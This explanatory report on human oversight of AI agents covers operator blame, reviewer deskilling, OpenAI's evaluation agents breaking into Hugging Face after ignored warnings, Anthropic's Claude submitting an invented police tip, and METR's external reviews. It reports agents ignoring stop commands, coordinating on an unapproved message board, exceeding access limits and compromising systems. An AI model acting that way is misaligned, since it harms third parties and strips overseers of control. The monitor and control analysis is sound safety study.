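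A user can also see and understand what an agent is doing wrong and still lack the control to stop it. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes how a researcher at Meta let an OpenClaw agent sort her email. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, but the agent's memory system dropped that instruction and it began deleting messages. She noticed and repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but these were only messages that the agent could ignore, and it continued until she shut down the program by hand.

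Stopping an agent does not fix its work either. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that correcting an agent midway did not work, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

### Moral crumple zones

A user who lacks these conditions may still get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish also calls these operators "liability sponges".

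One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Uber's software had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

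In both cases the operators contributed to the accident, but Elish argues that they received more of the blame than their limited control justified. She was writing about public perceptions, not legal liability, though she expected those perceptions to influence liability.

The pattern is not universal. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public almost two years after the first one, and by then investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Early evidence about causes may protect operators from blame, so an agent's users have their own reason to want good logs.

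Huang notes that a poor log might show 47 approvals from a user but nothing about where the approved steps were leading. An investigator who sees only the approvals will tend to blame the user, so deployers should also record what each request showed and how much time the user had to review it.

Passi and Singh apply Elish's idea to AI agents as a warning. They do not report that anyone at the laboratory took the blame for an agent's mistake. The risk is still clear, because a scientist who publishes an agent's analysis is accountable for it even if the software gave her no practical way to trace the calculation.

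### What developers and deployers should do

Passi and Singh want developers to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. With such a feature, Ryo could have clicked on the average speed and seen that it came from one fly, not the whole group as he expected. Developers should also explain what each setting does and adapt the information to the user. An expert on a high-stakes task may need the detailed record, while a novice may need alerts and a short summary.

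Deployers should secure access to logs and the right to an independent assessment before they adopt an agent, since a supplier may be less helpful after an accident. They should also define in advance what counts as an incident. Passi and Singh count departures from accepted methods as incidents, so the single fly would qualify even though the final numbers were acceptable.

Someone then needs the authority to act on the report. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers name the people who can halt an agent, cancel its credentials, demand a rerun or contest a result, and give those people the time and training to do so. Individual users need controls, their teams need review procedures and a way to escalate problems, and the organisation needs regular audits. Without the team and organisational safeguards, a junior scientist who distrusts an analysis might have to persuade the colleague who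 is waiting to publish it.

All of this slows the work, which Passi and Singh consider necessary in places. They cite Amazon, which required more documentation and a second reviewer for risky changes after major outages in its online shop. Executives called this "controlled friction". Passi and Singh do not test their recommendations, so a deployer would still have to measure whether the extra steps catch more errors.

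### Loss of reviewers' skill

Reviewers may get worse at their job even if the deployer follows this advice. In August 2026, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Passi argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who leave a task to an agent lose the practice they need to judge it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes the same argument.

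The position paper reviews other research and reports no experiment of its own. Its central idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about automated systems in 1983. In one example from aviation, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot handed control to the pilots, who failed to recover from a stall, and all 228 people on board died. According to Elish, the two junior pilots had mostly flown highly automated aircraft, and loss of skill may have been a major factor. The evidence on AI is newer and less direct. The paper cites early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing essays is very different from supervising an agent.

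Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems, so if tired reviewers approve any plan that reads smoothly, training may reward smooth, oversimplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. The steps are plausible, but the paper has no data showing that this has happened to a deployed agent.

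One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The three authors reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. This difference may make adapting harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. The authors partly accept a second objection, that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. They say that better tools would help, but that a reviewer who has lost the relevant skill cannot make full use of them, and that reviewers will still get tired during a long shift, whatever the interface.

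They therefore recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that no one approve a result they benefit from. They also suggest planting known errors, as Dayos could do with its engineers, and treating a missed one as a sign that the reviewer may need a break, a change of task or retraining. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data in performance reviews. Reviewers may hide their difficulties if a missed error can cost them a promotion.

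Another proposal is that reviewers record their own answer before they see the agent's. A laboratory could combine this with regular practice at doing analyses by hand. Suppose it runs 40 analyses a month, each of which takes six hours by hand or one hour with an agent, including review. The agent saves 200 hours a month. If a scientist also did two of the analyses by hand, choosing them at random and finishing before she saw the agent's version, the extra work would take 12 hours, or 6% of the time saved. She would keep in practice, and any difference between her result and the agent's would give the laboratory a reason to check the other 38.

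## Warnings that did not stop the work at OpenAI

In the biology laboratory, the people who found the error could also reject the result. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI staff had found signs of trouble three times in the preceding weeks, but each time the work either continued or soon resumed.

### An internal test with reduced safeguards

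During internal evaluations, OpenAI's models went beyond the limits set for them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. No customer product failed, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

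OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test because a model that refuses dangerous requests may get a low score, leading the company to underestimate what it can do. OpenAI uses the scores to decide what protection a model needs before release. When it later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that customers get, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of up to 100 or more.

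The need for an accurate score justifies removing safeguards that change what the model does, but not leaving out a monitor that only reads the model's work and alerts a person, since such a monitor doesn't affect the score. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already ran such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

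### From the first observation to the shutdown

The table shows who noticed what, and what they did about it.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using an unapproved message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the message board existed |
| 27 June | On-call staff, after an automated alert | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to the evaluation and the message board | They advised that the evaluation need not stop |
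| 5 July | Incident responders, after an outage | Agents had taken over a shared internal service | They repaired the service, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion, which it announced publicly | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | Incident responders, after another alert | Unusual use of internal accounts | They began stopping the evaluation that day |

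The decision on 27 June not to stop the work is the hardest to explain. OpenAI wrote that on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff determined this. If they only advised, someone else made the decision, and OpenAI has not identified that person or published the reasons.

One plausible reason the warnings did not stop the work is that a test of hacking skill sets off security alarms even when it runs as planned. A responder who traces an alarm to such a test may therefore consider it explained. But tracing activity to a test does not establish that OpenAI had permitted it. The on-call staff had found separate agents exchanging messages through an unapproved channel, which was not part of the test.

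The response on 5 July was much more forceful. Staff took the damaged service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness the agents had used. However, the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. They treated the incident as a compromised service, so once the service was repaired they had no obvious reason to keep the evaluations off. The day after the restart, agents were again exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the alert that on-call staff had judged tolerable.

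The missing information was already inside the company. One team had seen part of it in late May, and on-call responders had seen more on 27 June. Those responders worked on incident response, as did the leaders who lacked the information a week later, so the finding got lost within that function as well as between departments. OpenAI's table of key technical events has dozens of entries, many timed to the minute. It covers the agents' actions in detail but includes very little about what the staff knew, and it omits both the late May observation and the 27 June alert.

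The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. They connected the activity to the intrusion at Hugging Face only on 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. It had shut down most of the research model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July staff found one more version still running.

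### Three kinds of staff and three kinds of problem

Ranjit Singh, who helped describe the four conditions for oversight in the biology laboratory, argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (2026) that the groups missed the connection because each was looking for something different. A research employee who reads the record of one task sees a model behaving oddly. Security staff see suspicious network traffic or misuse of credentials, and infrastructure staff see a service that has stopped working.

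Each view suggests its own remedy. The researcher might mark the task as spoiled and discard the score. The security team blocks a weakness and replaces passwords, and the infrastructure team restores the service. Each remedy is sensible given how that group sees the problem, but a company could do all three without anyone asking whether the agents would try again by another route.

More reviewers would not necessarily help. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with the evaluation organisation METR, counted about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. Someone who read one agent's full record might miss that its discovery had helped hundreds of others. As Singh argues, somebody has to bring the findings together and judge the evaluation as a whole.

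The refund agent's duty manager could act alone because one log and one alert covered the whole problem. At OpenAI, the record existed and alerts went out, but no one had both all the information and a clear duty to decide. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also attributes the missed warnings to gaps in monitoring and governance.

### Would better monitoring have prevented it?

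OpenAI has since tested its current monitors on records from the incident. These monitors use a model to examine an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI found that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI made this estimate itself, after the event. It had also used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this behaviour, and a detector improved with knowledge of one incident should do well on that incident. OpenAI did not publish a false alarm rate with the estimate. If the monitor had also raised 50 false alarms that week, staff might have given the real one little attention.

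Even if the estimate is right, an extra day helps only if somebody acts in that time. On 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluation, so at that pace one day would have been enough. But the alert of 27 June gave the company two weeks, and staff let the evaluation run. An alert based on the agents' own reasoning might have been more persuasive than one based on network traffic, since some agents wrote openly that their actions were probably unauthorised. That is a good argument for the new monitors, but their usefulness still depends on what the person who receives the alert is expected to do.

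### New rules for stopping a run

OpenAI addressed this in its August 2026 plan. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and tools to stop every run of a given type at once.

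Under the 30-minute rule, a responder who is unsure must pause the work. Before, she could let it continue unless something clearly required her to stop it. The rule would have required the staff on call on 27 June to pause the evaluation, because the alert was accurate and they had confirmed the activity behind it.

That is true only if OpenAI had put the alert in the most severe class. The company gives a breach of a critical security boundary as an example of that class, and someone could have rated the June activity lower because it was still inside the research network. How alerts are sorted therefore matters as much as the deadline, as it did for the tickets at Dayos. OpenAI is writing criteria for sorting them that will cover attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

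The rule will also stop some harmless work. Suppose the monitors send 10 severe alerts a week, of which nine are false, and staff can clear six of the false ones within half an hour. They then pause four runs, three of them needlessly. If each pause lasts six hours, the company loses 18 hours of harmless work a week to catch one real problem. This loss seems acceptable for tests of hacking ability. But if false alarms rose tenfold, staff would be under pressure to clear alerts quickly, and some would call an alert false without being sure.

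OpenAI has expanded its monitoring requirements to cover all reinforcement learning, and all evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its Astra models, it requires monitoring whenever they are used with tools.

OpenAI also stopped some training. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reported that the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewarded attempts, while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. The pause applied to its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, pending more evidence from smaller runs that the models behaved well. OpenAI described the cost and delay to its research as significant.

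OpenAI's plan promised to clarify who decides to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart, but it did not say which post would hold each power. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes a test for such promises. A company should name the person who owns the decision, give the date when the arrangement takes effect, publish a figure that others can measure, and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop. OpenAI had not publicly named who owns the decision, but its 30-minute deadline is a measurable figure. The shutdown in July and the training pause show that the company can stop work, although it did both after the breach.

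### Should a safety team approve every restart?

Singh focuses on the restart. In July, it came only two days after responders discovered how far the agents had got. He proposes that OpenAI's safety team assess the findings of research and security staff before any further work. The team could demand changes beyond repairing the service and withhold approval if the evidence was too weak. The company would have to record the evidence and reasons for any decision to restart.

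He draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. She used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way repeated judgements that the risk was manageable made technical problems acceptable. Someone sees a departure from what the design allows, decides it is tolerable, and nothing terrible happens. The next time, people treat the earlier decision as a reason to proceed, and problems that would once have stopped the work come to seem normal.

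The advice of 27 June looks like normalisation, since staff saw a clear departure from the intended test and accepted it. But people can become used to earlier departures only if they know about them, and the leaders who oversaw the July response did not know about the message board. The loss of that information better explains the restart.

Singh's remedy would help with both problems. If a safety team had been required to question research and security staff before 7 July, it would probably have heard about the message board and the earlier internet access. It could then have seen that the repair closed one route but left the agents just as inclined to look for another. Live monitoring of the evaluation, which OpenAI already had the technology to provide, would have been a reasonable condition for restarting.

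Singh does not estimate how much the proposal would delay work. Suppose each review takes three days, and a breach sets the company back 14 days, the length of OpenAI's training pause. If the company counts only its own lost time, reviewing every restart saves time only if it prevents a breach more than once in about five reviews (3 ÷ 14 = 21%). Few restarts are that dangerous. If the company considered a break-in at another firm as bad as 300 lost days, the review would be worthwhile at a risk of 1%. Whether to require reviews therefore depends heavily on how much weight the company gives to harm to others, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the team whose work is waiting.

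The company could reduce the burden by requiring a review only when an agent has crossed a limit, rather than after every outage. The July restart would still have required one, because responders already knew that agents had gained unauthorized access. A team that had to approve dozens of routine restarts each month might also start approving them by habit, as users of coding agents do with permission requests.

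Delay can also reduce safety, because a company learns from evaluations what its models can do before customers get them. A safety team that takes the blame for every breach but none for delays has a reason to refuse too often. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a related point about surgeons who keep their death rates down by turning away the sickest patients. They recommend that reviewers judge a decision by whether its owner disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings in writing, not by how it turned out.

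Written reasons would have been useful on 27 June too. If the on-call staff had been required to write down why the evaluation could continue, the leaders responding to the outage a week later could have found the note. Outsiders could also have learned from it whether the staff had weighed the risk or merely assumed that the alarm was part of the test. But such a record exposes the company to criticism, and employees who fear being named may write as little as possible. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore show the full record only to an outside supervisor and publish a summary that names the owner of the decision but protects the people who objected.

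A safety team inside the company has the same employer as the researchers. If its members can lose a promotion for delaying an important run, their formal power to refuse may have little effect. Rosenbacke and colleagues want decisions to be challenged by people whose pay and promotion do not depend on those decisions being approved. They compare this protection to Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production and nobody may punish her for it.

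### What the outside investigators could not assess

Outsiders have seen much more evidence about the agents than about these decisions. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the models' behaviour and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the text republished in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They focused on the period from 7 to 13 July.

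That period begins on the day the evaluations restarted, after the observation in late May, the advice of 27 June and the response to the outage. Singh points out that the agreed scope also excluded how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and whether its planned remedies were adequate. The investigators could reconstruct how agents worked together after the restart, but they were not asked to establish why managers had allowed it.

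OpenAI also had a say in what the investigators published. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. METR stood by its main findings but acknowledged that concern about whether developers would invite it back had influenced some of its judgements in drafting and redaction. An investigator who needs a company's permission for the next inquiry has a reason to be polite in this one, even if every statement in the report is true.

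Time also limited the investigation. The investigators needed AI tools to analyse so many transcripts, and they had trouble verifying the results before the work ended. CrowdStrike, a security company, separately helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser. The public account of who knew what before the breach therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI.

A wider inquiry would need the on-call notes from 27 June, the messages between teams before the restart, interviews with the people who made the decisions, and permission to criticise the remedies. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

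### Anthropic's false police tip

People at OpenAI received warnings and did not stop the work. Anthropic's problem was instead that it learned of some of its models' actions long after they happened. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes several kinds of unintended action in tests and internal use.

An automated test had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and included a police form for tips. The model submitted an invented tip suggesting it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates this to 18 July.

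Anthropic's disclosure came 83 days later. The police said their system had flagged the tip as spam and nobody had passed it on for investigation, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). If the form had worked as intended, a detective could have spent weeks on a false lead before Anthropic knew its model had supplied it.

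The cause was partly a gap in the instructions. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not prohibited submitting forms. A limit in the surrounding software, which IMDA prefers, would have prevented the tip by letting the model read pages during the test but blocking it from sending anything.

Anthropic judged that the cases in this disclosure had minimal effect and were much less serious than the break-ins it had reported in July and September, which happened during cybersecurity tests. The false tip was less damaging than the intrusion at Hugging Face, but it shows that an agent's mistake can reach a public authority without anyone at the company noticing. Anthropic told the White House about the cases involving government websites and notified each agency.

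Anthropic had also been slow to find a more serious incident. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. The search missed a fourth, from January 2026. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no other cases as serious as those four.

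After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations, a change also reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". In the meantime, its tests may reveal less about how models behave on real websites, since a copy of the web does not include everything an agent might encounter there.

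Anthropic's condition for restarting is better than the one OpenAI used in July. OpenAI resumed once it had repaired the service that agents had compromised, whereas Anthropic has made the return of internet access depend on whether it can detect the behaviour. Anthropic still decides whether it has met the condition, and it has a lot of room to interpret the word "reliably". It could test the monitor with planted cases, as Dayos could test its engineers, and publish the results. If the monitor caught all 50 of 50 planted cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, so the company would need around 300 cases without a miss to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%.

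## Outside review of Anthropic by METR

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and checked parts of the report in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its models. METR had only a few days inside OpenAI when it studied the agents' behaviour in that company's July incident.

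### What a risk report is

A risk report is a developer's own account of how dangerous its models are, what it does to limit the danger, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that only its staff use, because a model can do damage inside the company before release.

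Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model acted against the company's intentions. These safeguards include monitors that look for misconduct in internal use and software that blocks certain actions.

Readers cannot check such a claim from the report alone, because they see neither the monitors' alerts nor the cases the monitors missed. The report is written by employees of Anthropic, which wants to sell the models, and the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. Even careful staff can overlook weaknesses in a system they built. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. The August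 report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but Claude is the subject of that assessment.

Outside reviewers can also find simple mistakes. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and it cited a survey about how people used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected to the survey's wording and small sample. If none of 20 people surveyed believes that a model could do a certain job, the true share could still be as high as about 14%.

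METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published a second review that anticipated the changes. The review improved the report's argument but did not change the verdict.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

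Anthropic worries about automated research because it could bring other dangers before the company is prepared for them. Its policy sets a threshold at double the earlier rate of progress, or two years' progress in one, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year brings two ninefold gains, which multiply to an 81-fold gain.

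According to the public version of the August report, AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report.

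At 1.97 times the old rate, a company makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 23.6 months, just under the threshold of 24 months. Anthropic's public statement of "less than two" was literally true of that estimate, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That criticism is fair, because a company close to its own threshold should tell readers how close it is.

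In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It based these conclusions on the private report and extensive internal data.

The review appeared on 5 November, nearly three months after the report. By then METR had published evaluations of two newer models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The review came too late to change what Anthropic did with its July models, though it could still improve the next report.

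METR had much less access when it reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, or models acting against their developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but they could not examine the monitoring records.

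### Measuring how much AI speeds up research

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees to its own assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

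The result depends on choices in the analysis. Other choices gave figures between 1.1 (almost no acceleration) and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. These conclusions also draw on evidence that METR could not publish, so the index covers only part of the evidence behind them.

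Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects a doubling. The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the statement, but does not prove it.

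### More access, less published evidence

Anthropic had some control over the text of each of the four METR publications in the table.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's rights over the text | Effect on the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Review and edit | METR approved the final version |
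| Review of the August report on misalignment, October | The internal report only | Veto or redact | Minor changes, no redactions |
| Review of the August report on automated R&D, November | The private report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
| Assessment of AI-driven research, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

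The terms for the first evaluation come from METR (2026), which wrote the first draft under an unpaid agreement. METR explained in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The most thorough assessment was therefore the hardest for readers to check. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that its conclusions did not depend on any further redacted information, except where it noted otherwise. Readers of the November assessment had to rely much more on METR's judgement. This matters because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same evidence might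 have reached a different conclusion.

### What an assessor of unreleased models needs

Public information may not show a change already under way inside a company. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An assessor therefore needs a list of unreleased models, with dates and test scores.

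The scores alone do not show why progress sped up. Anthropic's threshold excludes a doubling that comes mainly from hiring more people or using more computing power. If a company doubled its progress while tripling its computing power, an outsider who saw only the test results might wrongly credit AI. METR's assessors therefore looked at computing power and staff numbers as well. They also received forecasts for a future model, which are relevant because Anthropic's threshold covers expected progress.

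Interviews can reveal what the figures leave out, such as whether engineers use AI to design experiments or only to code them. Evaluators could compare the engineers' answers with audit logs of what the models did. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems. If evaluators could search the same logs, they would depend less on the examples the company chose to show them.

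On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had workspace and company equipment at Anthropic's offices. Reviewers who can look up documents themselves can follow unexpected leads more easily than reviewers who receive a prepared folder and have to know what else to ask for. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Another team would need the same access to repeat METR's analysis.

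An assessor also needs the right to tell readers what is missing. Under the risk assessment approach it published on 14 October, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. If METR had lacked that right, readers could have mistaken the public index for its whole case.

### Who pays and who controls access

Anthropic did not pay METR for the assessment but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Most of its support comes from other sources, and in August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months.

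Under Anthropic's policy, an organisation conducting a full external review may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The reviewer's income, reputation and success should also not depend entirely on work with Anthropic and similar companies.

METR is unpaid, which helps it meet the financial test, but it still depends on developers for access to unreleased models. After the OpenAI inquiry, METR acknowledged that worry about future invitations had influenced some of its drafting. Donations cannot remove that pressure, because a company can still refuse to share its models.

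Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with several others. More evaluators would make the public less dependent on METR's judgement, but the company could then favour the ones that criticised it least. Under Anthropic's policy, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect members of its board, must approve the choice of reviewers for a full external review. This is a useful check, provided that the trustees ask why a critical reviewer was not invited back.

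### After an unwelcome finding

METR can publish findings but cannot delay a model. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on development and deployment, although the board and the trust must also approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. The policy firmly commits Anthropic to delaying its work only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

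The policy requires a full external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions that would prevent a safety researcher from judging its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated R&D.

A weakness of this rule is that when Anthropic judged itself below the threshold in August, it had no duty to have outsiders check that judgement. METR could check it because Anthropic had invited it to. The trust can demand a review in any case, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the trust had not asked for one.

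Anthropic's statement of 10 November should require a full review of its next heavily redacted report. However, the company based the statement on future models, so it could argue that none of its current models is highly capable. It could settle the question by committing to a full review now. Reviewers would then have 30 days to comment on the report, and Anthropic could withhold from them only what the law or the protection of its legal rights required. The reviewers would also judge whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable.

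### Employees who talk to evaluators

Interviews help an evaluator only if employees feel able to speak. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

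The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

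The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share information he isn't allowed to, and a company can apply a confidentiality rule too harshly to someone whose criticism it dislikes. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without seeing the messages and the rules that applied to them. Either way, other employees who are unsure what they may tell METR now have a reason to tell it less.

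Companies could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing with the evaluator, before work starts, on what staff may discuss and which channel they should use for sensitive files. Anthropic's policy protects staff who report possible violations of it, and bars contract terms that could discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. But it does not specify what employees may tell an evaluator. A written rule would also protect the company, which could then point to the exact limit an employee had crossed.

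### Reasons for secrecy and the replies

Anthropic says it keeps evidence confidential mainly because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That last reason is partly about safety. If METR had published which uses of AI saved Anthropic the most research time, rivals could have copied them and sped up too. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers of the redacted version cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

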